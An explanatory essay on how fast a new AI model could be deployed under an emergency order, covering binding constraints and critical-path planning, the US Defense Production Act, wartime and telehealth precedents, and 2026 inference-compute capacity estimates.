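# Binding constraints on emergency deployment of a new AI capability

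## What an emergency order can and cannot speed up

Emergency deployment is an attempt to put a new technology into wide use far sooner than ordinary buying, budgeting and training would allow. Governments have tried it in wars and epidemics, and companies try it when a rival is about to get ahead. It starts with an *emergency order*, a decision by a government or the head of an organization to override normal prices, queues, rules or habits to speed deployment. A *crash program* is an effort that accepts very high cost and waste in exchange for speed.

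Suppose a developer finishes an AI model today, and a government wants it in every hospital, ministry and power company next month. Copying the model is easy, because a trained model is a set of files, but almost everything else takes longer. Every answer the model gives requires *inference compute*, the computing power used to run a trained model rather than to train it. Supplying it takes chips, data centers and electricity. Analysts often count the chips in *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Staff also have to learn what the model is good for, managers have to change who does what, and in some fields, most obviously medicine, somebody has to show that the model works before anyone relies on it. Which of these inputs would grow quickly if a president or chief executive ordered it, and which would cause delays anyway?

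What an emergency order can speed up depends on what counts as deployed. *Access* means that people can open the tool, *use* means that they do, and *integration* means that an organization has rebuilt its work around it. A ministry that gives 100,000 employees a login on Monday has achieved access that day. If 30,000 of them try the model that week, it has some use. Integration comes when the benefits office drafts every decision with the model, has moved its clerks from writing to checking, and has settled who signs and who answers for mistakes. People report all three as "rollout", so a claim that a rollout took a week means little unless readers know which stage it refers to.

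### Stock, flow and minimum lag

At any moment, one input, called the *binding constraint*, usually limits how fast deployment can go. While that input is short, adding more of any other doesn't help. For example, if a hospital has a thousand doctors trained to use an AI system but no computing power to run it, training another doctor won't speed up deployment.

How fast a shortage eases depends on whether the missing resource already exists. The *stock* is what already exists and can be transferred, and the *flow* is what suppliers produce each month. Chips running in data centers today are stock, and an order can reassign them in days if someone is willing to take them from their current users. Increasing the flow of chips may require a new factory, which needs its own machines, builders and power.

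Some steps also have a *minimum lag*, the shortest time they can take however much money or authority is available. Concrete needs time to cure, and a medical trial that measures patients' health after six months can't finish in four.

### Crashing a project

Engineers worked out much of this logic in the 1950s. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989), in *The origins of CPM*, trace the critical path method to a scheduling project that the chemical company DuPont began in December 1956 and carried through with the computer maker Remington Rand Univac. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, described the difficulty as coordinating the many activities of a large engineering project toward one goal.

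In critical-path planning, each activity has a normal duration, the time it takes without extra spending, and a crash duration, the shortest time possible with extra spending. The planner also records which activities must wait for which others. The critical path is the longest chain of activities that must follow one another, and its length is the length of the whole project. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling: Mathematical Basis* (Kelley, 1961) expresses the sequence, durations and costs as a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Its solution gives the cheapest way to meet each possible finishing date.

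Suppose a hospital has to buy servers, which normally takes six weeks but can be rushed in three, and then install them, which takes two weeks or, if rushed, one. Meanwhile it trains its staff, which takes four weeks or, if rushed, two. Buying and installing make up the longest chain, at eight weeks, so the hospital still finishes in eight weeks if it pays only for faster training. If it pays for faster installation, it finishes in seven weeks, and if it also pays for express delivery, it finishes in four. If a week off installation costs less than a week off delivery, the planner pays for faster installation first. At four weeks, buying and installing take as long as training at its normal pace, so a delay in either chain would delay the project. Paying for faster training would still be a waste, because the servers can't be bought and installed in less than four weeks.

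When an order tells every department to hurry, much of the money spent on speed therefore doesn't bring the finishing date forward. The order can still be reasonable, because durations are guesses, and a planner who doesn't know which chain of steps will take longest can shorten several as insurance. A crash program does this deliberately. It is still worth asking, for each department, whether anyone believes its step could end up on the longest chain.

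The method assumes that extra resources save time or, at worst, do nothing. But they can also slow work down. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." This is now known as Brooks's law. Newcomers need time to learn the project, teaching them takes time from the people already doing the work, and a bigger team spends more of its time coordinating.

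A made-up example shows the arithmetic. A team of six has three months of work left, or 18 person-months, and the boss adds six newcomers. For two months the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up half of one veteran's time, so the veterans complete 6 person-months of work instead of 12. The full team of twelve clears the remaining 12 in the third month. They finish when the original six would have, on a much larger payroll, and any time lost to coordination makes them late. Six people form 15 pairs who may need to talk to each other, while twelve form 66. With a year of work left, though, the same newcomers would cut the time to finish from twelve months to seven and a half.

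Brooks admitted that his law was a gross simplification. The example suggests that it applies when the time left is short compared with the time it takes to train a helper, as is usually the case in an emergency. On the day a new model appears, few people know how to use it well, and everyone wants those few to do the work, teach others and answer questions.

### How long the wait is

A rough formula puts stock, flow and lag together. Let the target be $D$ users, each of whom needs an amount $a_i$ of input $i$. The usable stock of that input is $S_i$. New supply begins after $L_i$ months and from then on adds $f_i$ a month. The wait for the input is

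$$W_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S_i \ge a_i D \\[4pt] L_i + \dfrac{a_i D - S_i}{f_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If suppliers can build up several inputs at the same time, the deployment takes as long as the longest wait, but if one step can't start until another ends, those waits add up.

Suppose a hypothetical deployment has a target of 10 million users. Existing chips can serve 4 million, and from month 6 new chips arrive each month to serve another 1 million, so the wait for chips is 6 + (10 − 4)/1 = 12 months. One million users are already trained, and from month 1 courses train 3 million more each month, so the wait for training is 1 + (10 − 1)/3 = 4 months. The two waits run in parallel, so the deployment takes 12 months.

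| What changes | Wait for chips (months) | Wait for training (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Courses turn out twice as many people a month | 12 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Chip flow doubles | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Chip lag falls from 6 months to 3 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Each user needs half the computing power | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| The government takes over chips that could serve 6 million more users | 0 | 4 | 4 |

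Faster training does not bring the finishing date forward. Doubling the flow of new chips saves three months, as does halving the chip lag. Halving the computing power used per user, through rationing or a more efficient model, saves five months because every chip, existing or new, can then serve twice as many users.

Reassigning enough existing chips to serve 5 million more users cuts the total time to 7 months, saving one month per million users. Reassigning enough for a sixth million saves another three months, because nobody then has to wait for the first new chip. Training then becomes the binding constraint, and only then would faster courses help.

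The binding constraint also changes over time. On the first day there are enough chips for 4 million users but only 1 million trained people, so training limits deployment. By month 2 training has caught up, and the number of users stays at 4 million until new chips arrive in month 6. An official who identified training as the constraint in the first weeks would be right only until month 2. If a government needs only 4 million users, training is the only constraint, and deployment takes two months.

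A three-month safety test may lengthen the deployment, depending on when the government orders its chips. If it orders them only after the model passes, the deployment takes 3 + 12 = 15 months. If it orders them on the first day, the test runs during the wait for the chips and the total stays at 12 months. Ordering early saves three months, but the government may have paid for chips to run a model that fails.

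The formula is crude because real flows ramp up gradually and inputs depend on one another. New chips, for example, are no use in a building without power. The lag is also usually an estimate. Integration barely fits the formula, since reorganized offices can't be stockpiled.

### The Defense Production Act

The main US statute behind orders of this kind is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. Its operative titles are I, III and VII. Under Title I the president can require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other customers' orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), an overview for members of Congress. Title I also covers allocation, in which the government directs where scarce supplies go. It applies to services as well as materials, so in principle it could cover rented computing power as well as chips.

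In the formula's terms, Title I gives the government a larger share of the stock and a better place in the queue for the flow. It doesn't increase chip production, so any time the favored buyer saves comes from delaying other customers.

Title III is the part that can increase production. It lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, subsidies and purchase commitments, which are promises to buy a company's future output. In October 2026 the Trump administration announced up to $150 million of Title III money for petroleum production, storage and logistics at refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Such funding takes time to increase production because the recipient still has to build something. Title VII contains definitions and powers to collect information from companies,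 make voluntary agreements with industry and call up a reserve of volunteer executives.

The powers have conditions. To use Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. To use Title III, the president generally has to issue a formal determination of need. Purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies that add up to more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall require an act of Congress, but the president can waive this requirement in a national emergency or to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. Joe Biden used the waiver in February 2023, and Donald Trump used it in April 2026 for a series of energy projects.

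Limits on money and geography are harder to waive. The standing authorization for the DPA is $133 million a year, which is small next to the cost of chip factories and power plants. Congress can add far more, and it has appropriated at least $13.1 billion since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion in a single pandemic law. Title III incentives can go only to "domestic sources", which the act defines as businesses in the United States or Canada and, in some circumstances, Australia or the United Kingdom. A chip plant in Taiwan or a memory plant in South Korea doesn't qualify.

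The Defense Production Act (DPA) was once much broader. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress in 1953 let the titles lapse that had allowed the president to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control consumer and real-estate credit. Today a president can use the act to get to the front of a company's queue for chips, but not to seize the chips, fix their price or make an office learn a new tool.

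As of December 5, 2026, the Defense Production Act is in force, but most of it expires on December 11. Its main powers lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then revived them until January 30, 2026, and in December 2025 extended them to September 30 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The current date comes from a section of a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, September 1, 2026). The Senate passed that law 90–6 and the House cleared it 370–48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The same law bars the Defense Department from using the stopgap money to start new production or to raise production rates above the fiscal 2026 level, which is much of what a crash program does.

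*December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that at the end of November Congress had not passed another stopgap, though senators were discussing one that would run until February or March. It could also extend the DPA, as the September law did, but only if Congress includes that provision. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April, would renew the DPA until September 30, 2031. It would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, and abolish the Title III waivers. Under the bill, a president worried about losing an AI race would have to declare an emergency before giving any order priority.

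Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, so it will probably do so again. A lapse would mainly affect new orders. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a law firm's note on the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new priority contracts or add priority ratings to existing contracts until Congress acted, but existing priority contracts remained in effect. If the act lapses on schedule, a priority contract signed on December 10 will keep its priority, but an agency that planned to sign one on December 12 will have to wait for Congress.

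## Three earlier crash programs: uranium plants, aircrew and telehealth

The priority contracts available under the Defense Production Act resemble a system from the Second World War. The War Production Board, which directed American industry, rated orders to determine which ones factories filled first. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, gained more than any other program from the board's overriding instructions to factories, according to a history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization in charge. The project is one of the clearest examples of what priority can achieve when money is hardly a limit.

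### Oak Ridge: what the top rating bought

A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest. The Army built three plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate it. Y-12 bent beams of uranium with huge magnets, K-25 pumped uranium gas through fine barriers, and S-50 used tall columns with a hot side and a cold side. A fourth plant, X-10, was a small reactor that made plutonium, the other bomb material, and served as a pilot for the full-size reactors at Hanford, Washington.

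In July 1942 the project had a rating of AA-3, the same as other war construction. Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took over in September, wanted the right to use AAA, the highest rating. According to a history from the Y-12 plant, Groves wrote the letter of approval himself, took it to Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, and threatened to go to President Roosevelt if Nelson didn't sign. Nelson signed, and from September 26 the project could use AAA for any single item it couldn't otherwise get in time.

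When the Manhattan Project tried to buy $5 million of equipment from General Electric in early 1943, about 80% of the company's orders already had an AA-1 priority rating, so the project's AA-3 order would have had to wait behind them. The top rating, AAA, solved that problem but caused another at the Thordarson Electric Company in Chicago. By spring 1944, different branches of the project had more than 100 AAA orders there, mostly for filters and transformers, and each branch insisted that its own job mattered most. With so many orders sharing the top rating, the plant could no longer use it to decide what to make first. The Manhattan District recorded that the Army ended up scheduling almost all of the factory's production for about a year.

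Sometimes the constraint was skilled labor rather than priority in the queue. The Allis-Chalmers plant that made blowers for K-25 fell badly behind in 1943 and again in early 1944. The War Production Board froze its schedule and the Army put AAA priority ratings on $2.5 million of blowers, but production still lagged because the plant was short of skilled workers. In August 1944 the board ordered the company to move about 300 machinists there from its main plant.

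The project saved the most time when it found something that already existed. Using copper for Y-12's magnet coils would have left less for artillery shells, so the Army borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury instead. When Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, needed 70 machine tools in early 1944, manufacturers quoted four to six months. The Army found the tools in an aircraft factory on Long Island that was losing its contracts. It stationed an officer inside to stop anyone else from taking them and kept trucks ready to drive them west. Over the whole project, the Manhattan District obtained about 4,000 used machine tools and 5,000 new ones.

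The Army picked Oak Ridge partly because the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power producer, already generated electricity at dams nearby. TVA was expanding anyway, largely to power aluminum production for aircraft. It built Cherokee Dam in 16 months and Douglas Dam in 12 months and 17 days, according to TVA's *Powering World War II*.

Reed checked the records in *Kilowatts to Kilotons* and found that Oak Ridge used about 0.9% of the electricity generated in the United States at the peak in August 1945, far below the one-seventh often claimed. The site's power lines could deliver 310 megawatts, about an eighth of TVA's capacity, and Reed suspects that someone confused TVA with the country. TVA had added about 1,000 megawatts since November 1942, more than three times what Oak Ridge could draw. Oak Ridge took a large share of one regional system while that system was growing fast,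 so it is a poor precedent for diverting a large share of a nation's electricity.

### From groundbreaking to output

The four plants took very different times to produce anything.

| Plant | Construction began | First product | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-10, pilot reactor | February 1943 | November 1943 | About 9 months |
| Y-12, magnets | February 1943 | Early 1944 | About 12 months |
| K-25, gas barriers | June 1943 | By April 1945 | Up to 22 months |
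| S-50, hot and cold columns | July 1944 | September 1944 | 69 days |

Much of the difference came from how much of the design existed when construction began. The project skipped pilot plants and went straight from laboratory research to full-scale construction of its uranium plants, according to a history by the Department of Energy (2010). The contractor broke ground at Y-12 on February 18, 1943, a month before the engineers settled the design. Groves wanted the first "racetrack", an oval of 96 separation tanks, in operation by July 1.

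Staffing didn't delay Y-12, because the operating company hired and trained almost 5,000 people during construction. But when the first racetrack started up in the fall, tanks leaked and slid out of line, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnets. Groves shut it down on December 15 and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The next racetrack ran only a little better. By the end of February 1944 it had produced about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12%, and Y-12's own timeline dates the first shipment to March 1. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of far more enriched uranium, which Oak Ridge didn't finish producing until the summer of 1945, so by that measure the wait for useful output was more than two years.

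A pilot plant would probably have exposed the dirty oil and leaking tanks on a small scale, but it would have taken months to build and run. Without one, engineers found the faults in full-size machinery, and Y-12's first four racetracks were operating together by April 1944, four months late. Skipping the pilot may well have saved time overall.

For plutonium, the project did build a pilot plant, X-10, while it was building the main plant at Hanford. Chemists at X-10 found that one stage of the extraction process needed a different chemical, and DuPont, which was building Hanford, changed its plans in time. Other steps could not overlap. Uranium from a reactor had to sit for several weeks while its radioactivity decayed before chemists could extract the plutonium. Hanford's first reactor started in September 1944 and discharged its first uranium on Christmas Day. Los Alamos received plutonium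 from it on February 2, 1945.

K-25 was slow because nobody could make a good enough diffusion barrier when construction began. Workers started on its power plant in June 1943 and its half-mile-long main building in September. By mid-1944 the Army faced the prospect of an enormous building with nothing to put in it. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building* gives the final cost as $500 million. In April 1945 the plant was still enriching uranium to only 1.1%, according to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*.

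With both Y-12 and K-25 in trouble, Groves approved the S-50 plant in late June 1944. Twenty-one firms refused the job before one accepted, according to the Nuclear Museum. The National Park Service says the plant began enriching uranium on September 16, 69 days after construction started. It also had more accidents than the other plants, possibly because construction crews and operators worked in the same areas.

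Much of the work behind S-50 had happened before the 69 days began. The Navy had studied the method for three years and was building a pilot plant with 100 columns. S-50 was close to a copy of that plant, with 2,142 columns, and its steam came from K-25's power plant, which was almost complete. The 69 days also cover only the time to first output. The Department of Energy dates the finished plant to around March 1945.

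Groves had backed several methods because nobody knew which would work. In the end, the slightly enriched output of S-50 and K-25 went to Y-12 for further enrichment. Funding several methods reduced the risk from one failing, but the uranium still had to pass through one stage after another.

### Aircrew: the time it takes to train a pilot

Y-12 employed 22,842 people at its peak in May 1945, many of them young women from local high schools who watched dials and adjusted controls. It could hire and train operators while it was still being built. Air forces had a harder problem because a new pilot needed months of flight instruction.

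American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. German production rose from roughly 15,500 in 1942 to about 40,000 in 1944, despite the bombing. Training a US Army pilot took most of a year. It began with ground school, continued through three flying courses of nine or ten weeks each, and ended with practice on the aircraft the pilot would fly in combat. More schools could train more pilots at once, but could do little to shorten each pilot's training.

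The German air force, the Luftwaffe, barely grew despite the extra aircraft. Williamson Murray's history *Strategy for Defeat* lists 1,369 fighters and 1,758 bombers in May 1940, and 1,561 fighters and 1,604 bombers in January 1944. The Luftwaffe had lost almost as many aircraft as the factories built, and it was losing crews along with them.

The Luftwaffe responded by training more people, less thoroughly. The number of aircrew trained rose from 5,299 in 1942 to 12,164 in 1943, but only because the schools cut flying hours, according to the blog essay *Why did German air power decline in effectiveness during the Second World War?* (2021). Until late summer 1942, new German pilots had at least as many training hours as British ones. In the second half of 1943, Murray found, they had barely half as many. In the types of aircraft they would fly in combat, they had a third of the British hours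 and a fifth of the American. The hobbyist site WW2 Weapons gives a German total of about 160 hours in early 1944, which is consistent with Murray's comparison.

Commanders also took resources from the schools. When Soviet forces surrounded German troops in the winter of 1941–42, the Luftwaffe took transport planes from its advanced and blind-flying schools to supply them, and it lost many of the planes and crews. It did much the same for Stalingrad and Tunisia a year later. Murray concludes that these airlifts "mortgaged the entire training program". An emergency order can move an instructor to the front in a day, but it leaves the instructor's future students without a teacher.

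Some arithmetic shows why shorter courses can fail even as a way to get more pilots. Suppose the schools can provide $H$ flying hours a month, each student needs $h$ hours, and the front loses a fraction $\lambda(h)$ of its pilots every month. That fraction rises as training gets shorter. The force stops growing or shrinking when graduates equal losses, so its size $N$ is

$$N = \frac{H}{h\,\lambda(h)}$$

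With 30,000 flying hours a month and 300 hours per student, the schools turn out 100 pilots a month. If the front-line force loses 10% of its pilots each month, it settles at 1,000. Suppose the schools cut the course to 150 hours and turn out 200 pilots a month. If the monthly loss rate rises to 15%, the force grows to about 1,330. At 20% it stays at 1,000 but loses twice as many pilots every month, and at 25% it shrinks to 800. The shorter course enlarges the force only if the loss rate less than doubles. It will also look like a success at first, because the extra graduates arrive before the extra losses build up.

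Murray describes this as a vicious cycle in which losses shortened the courses, badly trained pilots died sooner, and the schools had to hurry even more. It is hard to separate the effect of training on the rise in losses from that of Allied aircraft, which were also becoming better and far more numerous. Accidents are better evidence of poor training because they happen without enemy action. In the first half of 1943, German fighter units lost as many aircraft to noncombat causes as to their opponents. The noncombat share fell afterward, which Murray suggests was probably because the Allies were shooting down new pilots before they could have accidents. Later in the war, the average German fighter pilot lasted between eight and thirty days in a front-line unit.

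Murray also reports that only eight of the 107 German aces with more than 100 victories joined their squadrons after mid-1942. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of the latecomers' worse training, because they also had less time to build up a score and faced stronger opponents. Shortages of instructors, modern training aircraft and, above all, fuel forced some of Germany's cuts in training.

Japanese pilots also became less experienced during the war. Japan began with excellent pilots, most of whom had flown at least 500 hours. By the end the average was just over 100 hours, compared with about 600 for American pilots, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, a postwar government study. Many of the Japanese carrier pilots in the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944 had trained for six months or less. Japan lost roughly 300 aircraft on the first day, while the Americans lost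 about 30. The Americans also had radar and better fighters, so training explains only part of the gap.

The United States largely avoided this choice by starting early. In 1939, more than two years before it entered the war, the government began paying for college students to learn to fly, and the Army hired private flying schools to give its cadets their first course. The Army had been training a few hundred pilots a year, but between mid-1939 and August 1945 it trained more than 190,000. It also brought many experienced pilots home after a combat tour, and some became instructors. German pilots had no fixed tours and generally flew until they were killed, captured or badly wounded.

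By early 1944 the US Army had more prospective aircrew than it needed and sent over 30,000 of them to the ground forces. That was wasteful, and some had given up other posts to fly. Still, a surplus of trainees is much easier to correct than a shortage, which takes about a year to fix.

### Telehealth: weeks instead of years

In the spring of 2020, American doctors moved millions of appointments to phone and video within weeks. Much of the change involved Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Before the pandemic, Medicare generally paid for telehealth only in certain, mostly rural areas, and patients usually had to travel to a clinic or hospital to take the call, according to the agency that runs the program (CMS 2021).

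Congress passed a law allowing the government to waive those limits, and the president signed it on March 6, 2020. On March 17 CMS announced that Medicare would pay for telehealth visits anywhere in the country, including at home, and backdated the change to March 6. The same day, the health department said it wouldn't penalize doctors who, in good faith, used ordinary video apps that might not comply with HIPAA, the medical privacy law. Medicare also stopped requiring doctors to be licensed in the patient's state, though state law still applied and many states had to waive their own rules. By the end of April Medicare was also paying for many visits by ordinary telephone.

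Seema Verma, who then ran CMS, reported that the number of Medicare patients using telehealth each week rose from about 13,000 before the pandemic to almost 1.7 million in the last week of April 2020. Annual telehealth visits rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to nearly 52.7 million in 2020, according to ASAHP's *Medicare Beneficiaries’ Use Of Telehealth* (2021), a summary of a federal report. Of the patients who used telehealth, 92% had visits from home. Total visits to clinicians still fell by about 11%, so telehealth replaced only part of the lost in-person care.

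The change took weeks because hardly anything had to be built. Patients had phones, and many had a computer and broadband. Doctors, who already knew how to practice medicine, had to learn only some software and new billing rules, a much smaller task than learning to fly. The waivers helped less where a doctor needed to do more than talk and look. Telehealth accounted for a third of visits to behavioral health specialists in 2020, but only 8% of visits to primary care providers and 3% of visits to other specialists, according to AHA's *HHS reports 52.7 million Medicare telehealth visits during pandemic* (2021).

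Some waivers probably mattered more than others. ASPE (2023), a report from the health department's policy office, found that doctors from another state provided only about 6% of primary care telehealth visits, and some of those doctors were presumably already licensed in the patient's state. The licensing waiver may have been essential for patients near a state border, but most of the growth came from visits with doctors in the patient's own state, which Medicare could now cover when the patient was at home.

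The extra 50 million visits a year can't all be attributed to lifting the restrictions, because the government lifted them just as clinics were closing and patients were afraid to sit in waiting rooms. If Medicare had issued the same waivers in 2019, use would surely have grown more slowly.

Later events support this. Nearly half of the patients in traditional Medicare used telehealth in the second quarter of 2020. In the last quarter of 2023, only about one in eight did, although Medicare's main payment waivers were still in force. Once clinics reopened, the rules were no longer the binding constraint, and many patients and doctors preferred to meet in person. Use nevertheless stayed far above its pre-pandemic level. Permission can also disappear quickly. The payment waivers lapsed on October 1, 2025, when the federal government shut down, and Congress restored them only in November.

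Video calls did need more computing power. Zoom, which until then had mainly served businesses, had at most about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019, more than 200 million in March 2020 and 300 million in April. These figures count a person once for each meeting they joined. Zoom's own data centers couldn't handle the load, so it rented capacity from Amazon, which at the peak was adding thousands of servers for it every night. In April Zoom also signed up Oracle, whose machines were handling hundreds of thousands of simultaneous participants within hours.

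Amazon and Oracle already had those servers ready to rent, and Zoom's software could run on them. Expanding so quickly was expensive, partly because many of the new users paid nothing. Zoom's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, fell from above 80% to below 70%. Cloud capacity was also limited. Microsoft, whose own video service was growing fast, restricted some free offers on its cloud and gave priority to health and emergency services.

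### A plant, a trained person or a permission

Before issuing an emergency order for AI, an official could work out what is missing. If it is a plant, much depends on whether a working one exists to copy and whether its main supplies are already available. S-50 had a Navy design and steam from a neighboring site, while K-25 had a site, money and thousands of workers but no barrier. For a data center, the equivalents would be a tested design, delivered chips and a live power connection.

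When trained people are in short supply, an official should instead check how long a newcomer takes to work safely without supervision, and how many more mistakes happen if the course is shorter. Drafting routine letters with an AI model may be more like watching a control panel at Y-12, while using one to help run a power grid could be closer to flying. The official should also find out whether the order would take the best users away from teaching, as the Luftwaffe did with its instructors.

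If a rule seems to be the obstacle, an official can ask people what they would do the day after it was waived. If they would still be waiting for equipment or training, the rule isn't the binding constraint. When telehealth rules were waived in March 2020, doctors could start treating patients by phone right away. However, some rules exist because nobody yet knows whether a tool is safe, and waiving them doesn't supply the missing evidence. Telehealth doctors had the same training as doctors who saw patients in person, so telehealth could rely on much of the evidence for ordinary medicine, but a new AI model may have no such record.

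Even with permission and willing users, telehealth depended on servers that others had already bought. A sudden AI deployment would need a similar reserve of chips.

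## Inference compute: the shortage of 2026 and the chips already installed

When demand for AI jumped in early 2026, developers found little spare capacity to rent. Much of the new demand came from *agents*, AI programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software with little supervision. Anthropic imposed aggressive caps on use and moved toward charging by usage, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, to free computing power. The rent on a Blackwell chip, Nvidia's successor to the H100, rose from $2.75 an hour to $4.08 in two months. Rents across all AI chips rose less, by about 30% as of May, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

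Anthropic loosened its limits in May, after it rented a data center from SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Prices in November and December are harder to judge, because the largest buyers were paying rates they had agreed to months earlier. Google's contract with SpaceX, quoted in Robonomics's *SpaceX*, sets a fee of $920 million a month from October, or roughly $11.50 per chip-hour for about 110,000 chips. Anthropic's June terms came to about $5.30 per chip-hour for a mix that included older chips. In October, Anthropic expected its SpaceX bill to reach $3.1 billion a month in December, up from $1.25 billion under the June terms, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Companies rarely sign such contracts if they expect cheap chips elsewhere, so large blocks of capacity were probably still scarce at the end of the year.

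### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles text as *tokens*, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. It first reads the whole prompt at once (*prefill*) and stores intermediate results for each token in a memory area called the KV cache. Then it writes the answer one token at a time (*decoding*). For every new token, the chips must read the model's parameters and the user's cache from memory again. Prefill speed depends mostly on how fast the chips calculate, while decoding speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processors.

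Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. It runs on a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The parameters fill 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the model takes about 0.87 milliseconds. That pass can produce the next token for many users at once. If $B$ users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, the time in milliseconds to serve them all is roughly

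$$t(B) = \max(1.5B,\; 869 + 0.5B)$$

The first term is the time spent calculating, and the second is the time spent moving data. Reading the model a thousand times, once per token of the answer, takes 869 milliseconds, and the users share that time.

| Users at once | Time to serve everyone (seconds) | Output of the whole rack (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1,150 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 23,000 |
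| 100 | 0.92 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1.30 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 | 667,000 |

Serving 100 people at once takes only 6% longer than serving one. Beyond 869 users the chips are calculating all the time, and extra users make everyone wait longer. These are ideal figures, and real racks lose time to communication and imperfect software. An emergency deployment could waste chips if every hospital insisted on its own isolated rack. With 20 people using it at a time, each rack would produce about 3% of what it could. A shared service would need far fewer chips, though hospitals would have to send patient data outside the building.

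Agents need much more computing power than chatbots. A coding agent reads files, runs a test, reads the error message and tries again, and all of that text accumulates in its context. At 128,000 tokens, the cache for one Kimi session is about 4.5 gigabytes, and the chips must reread it for each new token. The computation needed for prefill also grows faster than the context, because the model compares each token with the ones before it. Long conversations can fill the chips' fast memory and force operators to move caches to slower storage, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3*.

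An agent also keeps working while its user is away. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million per person per day. An average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, uses about 6,800 tokens, so the average Meta employee used the equivalent of about 3,500 such requests a day.

### How many sessions the chips could run

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second the world's Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. It counted 3.4 million chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and assumed that each user needs at least 35 output tokens a second. Dividing the total output by 35 gives the number of sessions that could run at once.

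| Length of prompt (tokens) | Output of all chips (tokens a second) | Simultaneous sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000, general use | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000, typical coding agent | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000, long agent session | 0.5 billion | 14 million |

A session here means one continuous stream of text. One session can serve many people chatting, because they spend most of their time reading and typing, but an agent may use one all day.

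The estimate assumes that every chip is installed and available, although many were training models or running other services. It also uses a fairly cheap model, Moonshot's Kimi. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5, its leading model that spring. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price was profit and that Moonshot sold almost at cost, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to run. If so, the chips could support only about 4 million long agent sessions, in a world with around 30 million software engineers.

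Other assumptions make the estimate too low. It leaves out 60% of the world's computing power, though much of that is in older chips that are worse at this work. It also treats each request as new, whereas a real agent can often reuse the cache from its previous step and avoid rereading most of its input.

The supply has grown since then. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026). Newer chips explain most of the difference. A year of growth at the 4.6-fold rate would raise the Blackwell estimate from 14 million long sessions to about 66 million by the end of 2026. That is probably too high, because the rate covers all chips and Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Its May forecast of 3.4-fold growth would give about 49 million.

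Demand may have grown even faster. Epoch AI found in May that Google and the industry as a whole were each processing about ten times as many tokens as a year before. But it also concluded that the Blackwell chips alone could have handled all the world's AI traffic at the time, provided prompts were short or medium-length. The shortage that spring was therefore partly a problem of distribution, as the companies with the longest queues did not control most of the chips.

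### Giving one developer everyone's chips

OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. An emergency order that gave it all the rest would provide a one-time, seven- to tenfold increase in its computing power. The range mostly reflects uncertainty about how long chips take to install. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. At the 3.4-fold annual growth that Epoch AI forecasts for inference, an increase that large would otherwise take a year and a half to two years.

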